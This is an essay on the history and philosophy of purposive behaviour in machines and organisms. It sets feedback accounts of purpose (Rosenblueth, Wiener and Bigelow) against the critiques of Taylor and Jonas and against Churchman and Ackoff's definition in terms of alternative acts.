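# Purposive and nonpurposive behaviour in machines and organisms

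## Pursuing an outcome and merely producing one

In 1950, the philosophers and systems theorists C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff defined purposive behaviour as behaviour in which an organism or machine can produce the same outcome by several different acts in the same circumstances. Nonpurposive behaviour may produce its outcome just as reliably, but by one fixed reaction to each circumstance. The distinction belongs to the philosophy of science and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It bears on the old question of when talk of a goal adds something to a plain account of cause and effect, and when it is a figure of speech.

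Four examples help distinguish pursuing an outcome from merely producing one. A stone loosened high on a hillside rolls to the valley floor. A thermostat holds a room near 20 °C through a cold night. An autopilot keeps an aircraft on its heading in gusty air. A hungry rat runs a maze with three corridors to a food box, and if the experimenter shuts one, the rat takes another and eats.

An observer who records only the end state cannot tell which of these pursue their outcome and which merely produce it. All four reach a predictable end from many different starting points, and the stone is probably the most dependable of them. Krippendorff (1986), in *A Dictionary of Cybernetics*, illustrates a "basin" of states with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's picture of a region ringed by watersheds, in which every river ends in one of its lakes. A valley with a loose stone in it is nearly the same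 picture. The dictionary uses the word "equifinality" for behaviour oriented towards certain final conditions wherever it started. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought that equifinality set organisms apart from physical devices, and Krippendorff remarks that computer models have since blurred that line. But "oriented towards" assumes that the behaviour pursues those conditions, which an observer would have to show. Water reaches a lake from every slope of the basin, and nobody supposes that it is trying to, so reaching an end from many starting points does not show that the end is pursued.

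A change of path does not show that an object is pursuing an outcome. A stone rolling downhill that strikes a boulder glances off and continues down by another line, which looks a little like the rat's detour. The difference shows when the stone rolls into a hollow halfway down and stays there.

### James's filings and Romeo

James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, based his account of mind on failures to get round an obstacle. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it for as long as the magnet is there and never go round the edge. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water, but under an inverted jar they lodge against its roof, although a short descent to the rim would free them. Romeo, with nothing in his way, moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings, but if a wall is built between them,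 he climbs it or finds another way round. A frog under the same jar swims up, meets the glass, and explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

James summarised the living cases as "the fixed end, the varying means". With the filings, the path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on what lies in the way. He drew from this a criterion of mentality, the pursuit of future ends together with a choice of means for reaching them.

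He also reported experiments in which physiologists had relied on the same test. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it away with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often wipe the spot with the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that no mere mechanism would do this, since pulling a shotgun's right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Friedrich Goltz reasoned similarly about frogs without cerebral hemispheres, which could still escape from under a glass bell.

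James declined to say whether these arguments were sound, and his next chapter gives reasons for caution. The spinal frog's wiping movements are so regular, he wrote, that they almost resemble those of a jumping-jack on a string. If using suitable means were enough to prove a mind, every reflex would prove one, since eyelids that close on a cinder serve their owner as well as legs that run for a train. Some writers had concluded that feeling directs even the lowest reflexes, and others that mechanism explains even voluntary acts. James's criterion required a choice of means but included no way to tell a choice from a reaction, so it could not settle the dispute.

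James's account has a second gap. He held that when conditions change, an intelligent agent changes its activity but keeps the same end. Taken literally, this describes a thermostat as well as Romeo, since on a colder night the furnace runs for longer and the room stays at 20 °C. James could still exclude the thermostat, because he added that the idea of the unrealised end helps to determine what an intelligent agent does. But nobody can observe such an idea in a rat, and much of the later work on purpose tries to do without it.

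### One act under two descriptions

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, which includes the movement of a stone. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, used the word for events in a system that are necessary or sufficient for another event, in the system or around it. In this usage, behaviour refers to events whose consequences are of interest, and the consequence is the outcome. The environment is everything outside the system that can change the system's state.

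The observer partly decides where a system ends. Ackoff points out that the temperature of a room can count as part of its heating system or as part of that system's environment. This choice affects how particular cases are classified when a definition depends on whether the environment stayed the same. Shutting a corridor changes the rat's environment, so its detour is a different act in different circumstances, as is the thermostat's response to a colder night. But if all three corridors are open, nothing else in the maze has changed, and the rat goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday, then two different acts have led to the same outcome in the same environment. Churchman and Ackoff built their definition on this case.

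We need two kinds of description to say that the two acts differ but achieve the same thing. A morphological description gives an act's structure or form, for example that the rat turned left, ran two metres and pushed a flap with its nose. A functional description gives what the act produced, whatever its form, for example that the rat got to the food. Monday's and Tuesday's runs have different morphological descriptions but the same functional description, as do the frog's right-footed and left-footed wipes.

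*On Inquiring Systems* (Churchman, 1962) uses an electric stove to explain the difference between morphological and functional classes. Two knobs turned to the same position belong to one morphological class. All the positions that will boil a pot of water belong to one functional class, even though the positions differ. Movements of the same morphological class can also have different results, since the same left turn leads to food in one maze and to a blank wall in another. An experimenter who recorded only limb movements would miss what the rat's runs have in common. Recording only "reached food" would leave out the fact that the rat had more than one way of getting there, and the record would look the same as one of the stone's descent.

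(The word "functional" is a trap for anyone who reads the 1943 paper alongside the later ones. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a study functional when it examined an object's internal organisation and treated its dealings with the surroundings as incidental. That is close to the opposite of the sense given here.)

### Negative feedback in a thermostat

Unlike the stone, the thermostat and the autopilot have a mechanism that responds to error. Negative feedback is control in which the difference between the present state and a reference state drives action that reduces that difference. One cycle of a thermostat set to 20 °C, with half a degree of slack on either side, runs as follows.

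1. The room loses heat through its walls and cools to 19.5 °C.
2. A temperature-sensitive part, such as a strip of two metals that bends as it cools, closes an electrical contact.
3. The current starts the furnace, and the room warms.
4. The strip warms with the room and straightens. At 20.5 °C the contact opens and the furnace stops.
5. The room begins to cool, and the cycle starts again.

The furnace's output, heat, changes the reading that switched the furnace on. This return of output to input is called feedback. It is negative here because it counteracts the departure from the setting. Positive feedback adds to the departure, as in Krippendorff's example of a growing city creating opportunities that draw in more people.

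An autopilot works on the same principle, but with a compass heading instead of a temperature. When a gust turns the aircraft, the instruments register the deviation and the controls move to reduce it. Bodies also work this way, and *The ASC Glossary* of the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces Ashby's example of carbon dioxide in the blood. When the amount rises, breathing becomes faster and deeper and the body exhales more of the gas; when it falls, the reaction reverses. In Ashby's general formula, when a disturbance starts to push a vital quantity outside its limits, the start of that change triggers the mechanism that opposes it.

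A rolling stone has nothing that corresponds to steps 2 and 4. No part of it registers the distance to the valley floor or acts on such a reading, so it stays in the hollow. Feedback is therefore a real difference between the stone and the thermostat.

The steam-engine governor damages an argument that William James took from the philosopher Otto Liebmann. Liebmann said that a slow clock obeys its mechanical laws as faithfully as the best chronometer, and that one cannot imagine it noticing the fault and trying to correct it. This is true of clocks, but steam engines had carried governors for about a century when James wrote. A governor corrects the engine's speed by throttling the steam when the engine runs fast and admitting more when it runs slow. Whether or not the governor notices anything, the correction needs no mind.

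### Explaining by what comes later

Explaining things by their ends, or purposes, is called teleology. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. Scientists have long distrusted such explanations because they seem to make a later event cause an earlier one. For example, one might say that a rat turned left because the turn would bring it to a box of food ten seconds later. As a causal claim, this makes reaching the food the cause of the earlier turn. The problem is worse if the experimenter has secretly emptied the box, because the rat still turns left but the meal that supposedly caused the turn never happens.

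James contrasted a pull from in front with a push from behind, and observed that nobody any longer thinks iron or air is pulled from in front. For agents like Romeo, he still treated the end as a cause, but as a present idea: Romeo's idea of reaching Juliet exists before he climbs and helps to produce the climb. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had lost its standing chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists had rejected the useful notion of purpose along with this implication. With feedback, the cause comes before the effect. A thermostat's contact closes because of the temperature reading at that moment, not because of how warm the room will be half an hour later.

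Churchman gets the same order by definition. In the scheme he took from his teacher Edgar A. Singer Jr., one thing can produce another only if it comes first. Purpose then concerns the range of acts open to an individual and what those acts have in common, and no single act has to be caused by something that happens after it.

### Gunnery and philosophy

Two groups took up the question in the 1940s, one from wartime engineering and the other from physiology. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, known for his account of how the body keeps its internal conditions steady.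 *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a retrospect on those years, describes the problem that the physiologist and the mathematician shared as one of signals in closed paths, whether in an organism or a machine. Their 1943 paper made correction by feedback the mark of teleological behaviour.

Churchman and Ackoff came to the question of purpose from philosophy. In *Re-Creating the Corporation* (1999), Ackoff names Singer first among his three principal teachers and Churchman as another. In their reply to the feedback account, "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" (*Social Forces*, 1950), they wanted a definition that an experimenter could apply. An experimenter watching a rat in a maze cannot record James's unrealised end, but can list the different acts the rat can perform there and what each act produces.

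### Purposive, purposeful, goal-seeking

These words change meaning from one author to the next, and sometimes within one author's career. The 1943 paper calls behaviour "purposeful" if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and acknowledges that this definition is vague. Ackoff's 1971 classification gives each of the three words its own technical sense. The management scientist Peter Checkland uses another pair of meanings, which the Open University teaches in *Purposeful and purposive behaviour*, part of a course on systems thinking.

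| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | purposeful | open to interpretation as directed to a goal |
| Churchman | purposive | able to produce the alternative means to an end, with ends weighted by the individual's own values |
| Ackoff | goal-seeking | able to respond differently to the same event, in an unchanging environment, until a particular outcome results |
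| Ackoff | purposive | seeking different goals in different initial states, where the goals share a property and the system does not choose among them |
| Ackoff | purposeful | able to change its ends as well as its means under constant conditions |
| Checkland, in the Open University course | purposeful | willed |
| Checkland, in the Open University course | purposive | such that an observer can attribute a purpose to it |

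In Checkland's usage, a thermostat is purposive if somebody finds it helpful to describe it that way. Krippendorff goes further and places purpose in the relation between a thing and its user, so a thing has a purpose if it might further someone's aims. No experiment on the thermostat alone could overturn either judgement, because both depend on the people who describe or use it.

From here on, "purposive" means able to produce one outcome by structurally different acts in the same environment, except when discussing another author's sense of the word. "Purposeful" appears only with an author's name attached. "Goal-directed" describes behaviour organised around an outcome, without implying any particular definition. Among Ackoff's later terms, "goal-seeking" is the closest in meaning to "purposive" as defined here, while his own 1971 "purposive" means something else.

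## Purpose as correction of error, and the objections to it

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by asking, in order, whether the object itself supplies the energy, whether the behaviour is directed to a goal, whether signals from the goal correct it along the way, and whether it allows for where the goal will be later. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a "no" puts the behaviour in a class that they do not divide further. They admit that they chose these questions because they lead to purpose and prediction, and that someone else could equally divide behaviour into linear and non-linear. They wanted a scheme that an observer could apply in the same way to a torpedo and a cat, using only their inputs and outputs.

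### The four questions

In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own reaction. It may have stored that energy long before, but whatever triggers the reaction does not power it. A thrown object is passive because the throw supplied all its energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues also count a soaring bird as passive, since it only controls energy that stays in the air around it. They ask about purpose only in active behaviour, which has the odd result that a gull soaring towards a fishing boat has no purpose in their scheme unless it flaps its wings.

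They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation", in time or space, with another object or event. To show that purpose is more than an observer's interpretation, they turn to human action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. They think this explains why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, since the stimulus activates the output pathways but not a purpose. They may be right about people, but the argument is harder to apply to a torpedo, which cannot report what it chose. They call their own definition "operationally largely meaningless" but keep the concept because they find it useful.

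In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives two good reasons not to let goals depend on an observer's interpretation. Undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals, and a marble does not acquire the goal of returning to the bottom of a bowl because someone cares whether it does.

The machines that Rosenblueth and colleagues reject make their idea clearer than the definition does. They were answering the view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is a plain counterexample, because its makers design it precisely to have no purpose. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but there is no particular condition at which its movement is aimed, and the hands pass twelve and carry on. People use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is no part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism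 passes, because reaching the target is part of how it works. Engineers call machines of this kind servomechanisms. (The clock fits awkwardly into the table that sums up the scheme, where the only place for active behaviour without a purpose carries the label "random".)

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback, and reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that does. Continuous correction is most useful when the goal moves, but it can also make behaviour worse. For example, a machine that steers towards a moving lamp by the direction and intensity of the light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely until it misses the lamp.

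1. The lamp moves left. The machine turns left to follow it and overshoots badly.
2. The lamp is now far to the machine's right, so the machine receives an even stronger signal and turns right.
3. It overshoots again, by more than before, and the swings grow until it misses the lamp.

Engineers prevent this by damping, which takes energy out of the swings. The authors saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. The authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

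The patient's case is a good example, but it counts against the view that purpose is the correction of error. The patient wants to drink as much as anyone does, even though error correction has failed. This suggests that feedback is a means of carrying out a purpose and not the purpose itself.

Finally, purposive behaviours differ in how much prediction they require. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew of no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which they call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. By this count, the wartime anti-aircraft predictor had a second-order task, because it had to forecast the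 paths of both an aircraft and a shell. Pickering records that the predictor project was not a success.

Prediction needs information about time and about at least one direction in space, so an organism's senses limit what it can predict. On this account, a bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because a smell indicates only distance, by its strength. The nervous system also limits prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals. They hoped these orders of prediction would lead to a graded series of tests for organisms, but reported no such test.

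### The frog's strike

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but two sentences later they define a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. For example, a frog strikes at a fly, or a snake at a frog, so fast that visual signals arising after the movement starts are unlikely to reach the muscles in time to correct it.

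Their argument supports only a weaker requirement, that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour "at some time". The frog meets this requirement because it saw the fly before it struck. But that signal is not feedback in their sense, because there is no error to correct until the frog has acted. One might instead treat several strikes as one act. A frog that misses, turns and strikes again then corrects its error, but only between strikes. Whether the frog has feedback therefore depends on where the observer decides that an act ends.

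Neither repair works for their other example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light and receives no signal from the object. Somebody saw the object and aimed the machine, so the machine is very much like a gun. A page earlier, they had denied that a gun is purposeful. If the aimed machine is purposeful, an aimed gun should be too.

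They could have avoided the trouble by defining purpose as feedback and dropping the frog example. Some readers thought they had done this. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", treats negative feedback as their criterion of purposeful behaviour.

### Teleology without a later cause

A target-seeking torpedo, like the thermostat, responds to a present signal, so explaining its behaviour requires no future cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues go further than such examples require, holding that purposefulness, as they define it, is independent of causality, whether the cause comes before or after the behaviour. They contrast teleology with non-teleology, not with determinism. A torpedo and a clock may both be fully determined, but only the torpedo corrects its course in response to its error.

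Calling behaviour "teleological" classifies it without identifying its causes. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that purpose is necessary for understanding certain modes of behaviour, but does not explain how. Presumably the label helps with prediction. Someone who knows that a torpedo homes on propeller noise can predict, without a wiring diagram, that it will follow the ship through any turn.

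### Three papers in one issue

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed three papers on the 1943 scheme. The philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University wrote the first, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow, and Taylor answered them. Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, published two years earlier, had made the subject famous. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) quotes Wiener's remark in that book that the 1943 essay was a statement of programme for a large body of experimental work, and gives this as a reason to examine the essay closely.

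Some of the problems he found are in the wording. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever something moves around it, as a lighthouse would when a ship goes by. Requiring a change in the object itself would have fixed this.

The word "correlation" matters more to the definition. As Taylor noticed, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses it once and never defines it. He took it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation between two things. On that reading nearly every process has a goal, because whatever stops must stop in some relation to something. Rózsahegyi considers a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite final position, but nobody needs to know that position to understand how the clock ran beforehand, so it is not a goal. That seems right, and it makes the definition depend on whatever governs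 the approach to the final condition, which is feedback, rather than on the condition itself.

But Taylor also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. An object is under negative feedback, he wrote, when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This definition fits a thermostat's whole cycle. If an engineer can describe the mechanism completely without a goal, someone must be adding the goal from outside the mechanism. Taylor suspected that people add it from their own purposes.

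Rosenblueth and Wiener open *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* by listing what Taylor had attacked, including their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system can reach a final condition. They remark that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the earlier paper. Rózsahegyi reports the examples they used in their defence: the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-sensitive servomechanism is the light, whether the machine is built to seek it or avoid it, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. They insist that what the designer wanted doesn't matter in any of these cases. They also complain that Taylor never said what he took purpose to be.

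Taylor granted the complaint in his rejoinder and offered an account based on belief and desire. Roughly, behaviour has a purpose when the agent wants something and believes that the behaviour will bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor added that agents can know their purposes without observing their own behaviour, which is true of people but has no obvious counterpart in a torpedo.

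He also denied that the cybernetic view was new. He said that Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples, and that in 1914 Stevenson Smith had collected many cases of the same kind, called them "auto-adjustment", and never mentioned purpose. If Smith could describe everything the feedback theorists described without using the word "purpose", the word needed further justification.

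Taylor's own account is no easier to apply. To find out whether a rat has a purpose, an experimenter would have to find out what it believes, and a belief, like the idea in James's account, cannot be observed. Allowing tacit beliefs makes the account harder to defend, because the man showed his belief about the chair only by sitting down on it. If that is enough evidence of a belief, a critic could say that the torpedo has a tacit belief about where the ship is.

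### Looking for what is not there

Taylor's most durable objection was that one can search for something that is not there. A rat still runs to its food box after the experimenter has secretly emptied it. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that signals from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour, but food that is not in the maze sends no signals. By their definition, the rat's run would have no goal, or at least not the goal of reaching food.

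The philosopher Israel Scheffler later traced this to an ambiguity in the word "goal". Rózsahegyi summarises his argument from *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). Purposeful behaviour aims at a final state and is guided by signals from the goal. But the final state comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send signals while the behaviour is going on. The signals must come from something that exists throughout, so the goal has to be the target object. The 1943 text supports his reading. It defines a goal as a final condition but later refers to a "moving luminous goal", and a final condition cannot move or shine. The goals of the torpedo, the light-seeker and the mechanical dog of 1950 are also objects. But if the goal is an object, there is no goal when the object is missing, so on this account a cat waiting at an empty mousehole is not waiting for a mouse.

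Rózsahegyi does not accept that the goal can be the object. A machine that seeks light and a machine that avoids it have the same object but opposite goals. They differ in the relation to the light that each ends up in, which the machine's internal structure determines. A ship's powered steering works in a similar way. One voltage represents how far the wheel has turned, another represents the rudder's actual position, and a motor moves the rudder by the difference between them. The signals that give the helmsman the route do not by themselves determine how the ship responds, since one could rig the same apparatus to steer at an angle to the route.

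This mostly answers the objection about the missing target. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a house with a broken furnace still has its setting. The room may never reach 20 °C, but the reference state against which the device compares it is present in the position of a contact. A searcher's goal can likewise exist without the thing sought, and the past explains how it got there. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives the example of people looking for misplaced car keys, who have a clear goal and are guided by experience they have already gathered. An experimenter can identify the rat's goal by putting things back in the box. If food ends the search and a block of wood does not, the rat was looking for food, even on the days when there was none.

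The reply departs from the method of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which was to study an object's inputs and outputs and leave its organisation aside, because a reference state is part of that organisation. An observer can still detect a reference state from outside, but only by asking what the object would do in other circumstances, which a record of a single run cannot show. The reply also does not cover the pursuit of impossible goals. People spent centuries trying to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882. No experimenter can supply that target and observe the response. Taylor's account handles this case better, because one has to mention what those people believed to say what they were trying to do.

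The missing-target objection therefore succeeds against the phrase "signals from the goal", but not against any account that locates the goal in a present reference state. It also does little to weaken Churchman and Ackoff's definition, since an individual may be able to produce an outcome but fail to do so on a given day.

### Stopped clocks and dead animals

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote on biology and technology, examined the phrase "final condition" in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). The "end" of a process can mean either the point at which it stops or its purpose, and a final condition is an end only in the first sense. Anything that comes to rest has a final condition. A clock left alone runs down, and an organism dies, which is the condition it reaches most reliably. Taken literally, the 1943 definition would make stopping the goal of the clock and death the goal of the organism.

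Perry had already suggested why people are inclined to talk this way. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he observes that people say a slowing body "tends" to rest because the later phase differs remarkably from the earlier one. The body does nothing new at the end of its path except stop, but people notice rest because it is the complete absence of motion.

The clock and the animal are harder cases for the 1943 scheme than the stone on the hillside. A falling stone has no energy source of its own, so the scheme's question about energy presumably excludes it. Bedau's marble, which rolls back to the bottom of its bowl from whichever side someone pushes it, is excluded for the same reason, since its energy comes from the push. But a wound clock stores energy in its spring and an animal stores it in its tissues, so both are active, and both reach a final condition.

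Requiring feedback excludes Jonas's cases. No part of a clock measures the tension left in the spring and speeds the movement towards zero, and a rewound clock does not work to undo the winding. An animal's feedback works against its final condition for as long as the animal lives. Jonas's cases therefore refute the final condition as a definition of purpose, but they are not evidence against control by error. The frog is again a problem because it has no feedback within a single strike. The strike can count as purposive only because of its final condition, and that part of the definition also admits the stopped clock.

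"Final" was a poor choice of word, because purposeful behaviour need not have an end point. A torpedo's run ends at a ship, but a thermostat goes on correcting the room's temperature for as long as it has power, and its correction is as real as the torpedo's. The lack of an end point therefore can't be what makes a planet's orbit nonpurposive.

### Having a purpose and serving one

Jonas's larger objection would apply even if the definition were perfectly drafted. He argued that feedback shows that the torpedo carries out a purpose, not that it has one. The purpose of sinking the ship belongs to the people who built and fired the torpedo. A torpedo steers itself, whereas a gun has to be aimed by a person, but in Jonas's view this difference does not give the torpedo a purpose of its own.

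Rózsahegyi comes close to this position but grants more to the machine. A hunting rifle fires in the same way whether or not there is an animal in front of it, so we can explain how it works without mentioning a target. A modern torpedo's whole operation changes when a ship comes within range, and any description of it has to say that it is directed at something. But people made the structure that directs it, and Rózsahegyi concludes that nobody can explain which goal the torpedo has, or why, without referring to human goals.

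But a sound-seeking torpedo might turn round and home on the boat that fired it, correcting its course all the way. Its makers wanted it to hit the enemy, so a crewman who reasons from their intention will wrongly predict where it is going. Bedau raises the general form of this case as a difficulty for accounts that define goals by a system's dynamics alone, because they will assign the wrong goal to a defective system. This is no difficulty for the crewman, because the feedback account correctly identifies what the torpedo is homing on, even though that differs from what the torpedo is for. Jonas disputes whether what it is homing on should be called its "purpose".

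Something can serve another's purposes and still have its own, as a sheepdog does. So the fact that people build torpedoes for their own ends does not settle whether a torpedo has purposes, and Jonas needed a separate account of what it takes to have one.

He gave one. The cyberneticists, he wrote, describe an animal in two terms, perception and movement, and leave out a third, emotion. A device that senses light and turns towards it has the first two. An animal also wants something, and what it senses matters to it because of what it wants. Jonas thought that wanting begins in need, and need in metabolism. An organism has to keep taking in matter and renewing itself, or it ceases to exist. A feedback machine can run or stand idle, and it is the same machine in either state. Living things therefore have a stake in what they do, and machines have none. (A torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds.)

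Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, come close to being an exception to the claim that an organism cannot stand idle without ceasing to exist. They can dry out, almost stop their metabolism for years, and revive when wetted. An organism's needs also don't determine which of its acts are purposive. Sweating, digesting and climbing a tree for fruit all serve its needs, but only the climbing looks like the pursuit of a purpose. Romeo has a purpose in climbing over the wall, though the climb serves no need of survival and may well get him killed. At best, then, we can use metabolism to identify which things can have purposes. An experimenter still has to observe what a rat does to find out whether its left turn was purposive.

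Bedau agrees that something must be at stake for a system to have a goal, but he does not require a metabolism. In his view, the marble in the bowl has no goal because its rolling benefits nothing. The rolling would benefit a creature that had the marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, or a person who used them to test whether a surface was stable. In either case the marble and bowl would become part of a goal-directed system, although they would move exactly as before. If he is right, two things can behave identically when only one of them has a goal, so no definition in terms of behaviour can be complete, whether it refers to feedback or to alternative acts.

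The torpedo that homes on its own boat is a problem for Bedau, since its steering benefits nobody. He could answer that torpedoes of its type usually benefit their users, but then the goal he assigns would be the users' goal, and the crewman would be no better informed. The marble is not a clear case of identical behaviour either. It moves the same way in the creature as on a table, but the creature, unlike the table, rights itself when the marble rolls to one side. Bedau anticipates this sort of reply and objects that a solar system can also be a large, complicated whole containing a simple equilibrium and have no goals. His objection rules out size and complexity as the difference, but it leaves open whether something more specific in what the whole creature does, such as the range of movements by which it can regain its balance, would distinguish it from a solar system.

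## The definition by different acts, one environment and one product

Churchman and Ackoff defined purposive behaviour by the different acts that can produce the same outcome in the same environment. Bedau's imagined creature, which has a marble for an organ of balance, may be able to right itself on the same patch of ground by shifting a leg, leaning over or spreading a wing. Churchman explicitly excludes the solar system from what he calls teleological. The definition depends on what it means for an act to produce an outcome, and Churchman and Ackoff took their account of production from Singer.

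### From Singer to *On Purposeful Systems*

Singer (1934), in *Beyond Mechanism and Vitalism*, argued that experiments cannot settle certain old disputes in science, since the best thinkers of every age had taken both sides and neither side had facts that the other ignored. He thought such disputes called for better concepts, and he offered the relation between producer and product as one. Miettinen (2008), in *Design*, finds this relation in Singer's books of 1924 and 1959, where it supports a theory of choice, purpose and free will. Ing and Metcalf (2023), in *Reframing Systems Thinking for Systems Changes*, record that Churchman supervised Ackoff's doctoral dissertation in 1947. That year they also wrote *Psychologistics*, a mimeographed manuscript. In 1950 they published a textbook, *Methods of Inquiry*, and a paper, "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics". The paper was the first to publish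 their definition, and Walter Buckley reprinted it in his 1968 sourcebook on systems research. Churchman edited Singer's *Experience and Reflection*, which was published in 1959. Ackoff and Emery (1972), in *On Purposeful Systems*, developed the project furthest. They started from the concepts of traditional mechanism and used them to derive function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness in turn, ending with a quantitative account of personality.

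### The cook and the stove

Churchman develops the rest of his definition with the same electric stove example he uses to separate morphological from functional classes. He describes the setup by the positions of the stove's four knobs, the temperatures of the burners and whether the water in the pots is cool, warm, simmering or boiling.

A knob turns, and at first nothing else changes. A little later the burner has a new temperature. Churchman calls the knob's position the producer of that temperature, meaning that if the knob had been in any other position, the burner would have reached a different one. Later still the water boils, and he counts both the knob's position and the burner's temperature as producers of the boiling.

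Suppose that knob positions 7, 8 and 9 would each boil the pot, and so form a functional class. This alone does not give anything in the kitchen a purpose, because the positions would form the same class even if a passing train shook the knob from one to another.

Churchman then adds a cook who can turn any knob to any position. Because one individual can now produce every member of the class, it is also a teleological class. The positions are the cook's means, the boiling water is the end, and the cook is a purposive individual. The members of a teleological class therefore share both a potential producer, here the cook, and a potential product, here the boiling water.

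Oddly, under this definition, whether turning the knob to 8 was a means to an end depends on positions 7 and 9, which the cook did not use. Churchman accepts this, writing that a thing is teleological because other things could exist that might produce the same results and have the same designer. A film of one evening's cooking therefore would not show whether the cook was purposive.

### Singer's three conditions

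The stove example uses "produce" informally. Churchman's exact definition, which he credits to Singer, compares two time slices, each the state of the world at one moment. Something A in one slice is a producer of something B in another if it meets three conditions.

1. A's slice comes before B's slice.
2. If B occurs in its place, A must have occurred in its place.
3. A and B are each only a part of their slices.

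A producer is necessary for its product because A must have occurred. Since A is only part of its slice, other things can also contribute. Miettinen gives the example of an acorn, which is necessary for an oak but not sufficient, since an acorn on a pavement will not grow into one. Ackoff calls the other contributors coproducers and gives the producer's environment as an example. For the acorn, these would include soil and rain. He also describes a producer as a "probabilistic cause" because the product does not always follow.

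A could be only part of a slice and still be sufficient, because a small part of one moment might be enough to bring about a small part of the next. Ackoff rules this out by requiring in his own definition that A be insufficient.

Churchman's other example is a running computer. If the computer would not give a certain output without a particular item in its memory, that item is a producer of the output. So is every other item that the output requires, and together they form a functional class, however different their structures. The computer needs all of these items at once. The three knob positions, by contrast, are alternatives, since the cook needs only one and cannot use two together.

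### How two acts can have the same product

Singer's condition that a producer must be necessary for its product seems to exclude the case the definition is about. Let A be the rat's left turn, A′ its right turn, and B its reaching the food in a maze where every corridor is open.

If a turn is a producer of B, the rat never reaches the food without making that turn. The rat cannot turn left (A) and right (A′) at once, so if both turns were producers, it would never eat. But it ate on Monday after turning left and not right, and on Tuesday after turning right and not left, so neither turn is a producer.

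The stove example has the same problem. Churchman explained production by saying that another knob position would have given another result. This is true of the burner's temperature but not of the boiling, because positions 7 and 9 would also have boiled the water. So by his explanation, position 8 produced the burner's temperature but not the boiling.

One could describe the act more broadly, as "turning into some open corridor". That act is necessary for reaching the food, but then no other act produces the same result. One could instead describe the product more narrowly, as the particular meal that the rat ate on Monday. If the rat would otherwise have stayed where it was, it would have missed that meal without the left turn, so the turn was necessary on that occasion. But a particular meal happens only once. To say that another act could have produced the same thing, one has to talk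 about kinds of act, environment and product.

Churchman, again following Singer, combines the two levels. He asks the observer to confirm that some items of a given structure have produced the product in a given type of environment, and that others have not. Every item of that structure then counts as a potential producer. Some of the rat's left turns have produced a meal, and others have not, perhaps because the rat stopped to groom. Every left turn in a maze of that type is therefore a potential producer of a meal, and so is every right turn. The contradiction has gone, because neither kind of turn has to occur every time the rat eats. (Taken literally, the rule leaves out an act that has never failed, which Churchman can hardly have intended.)

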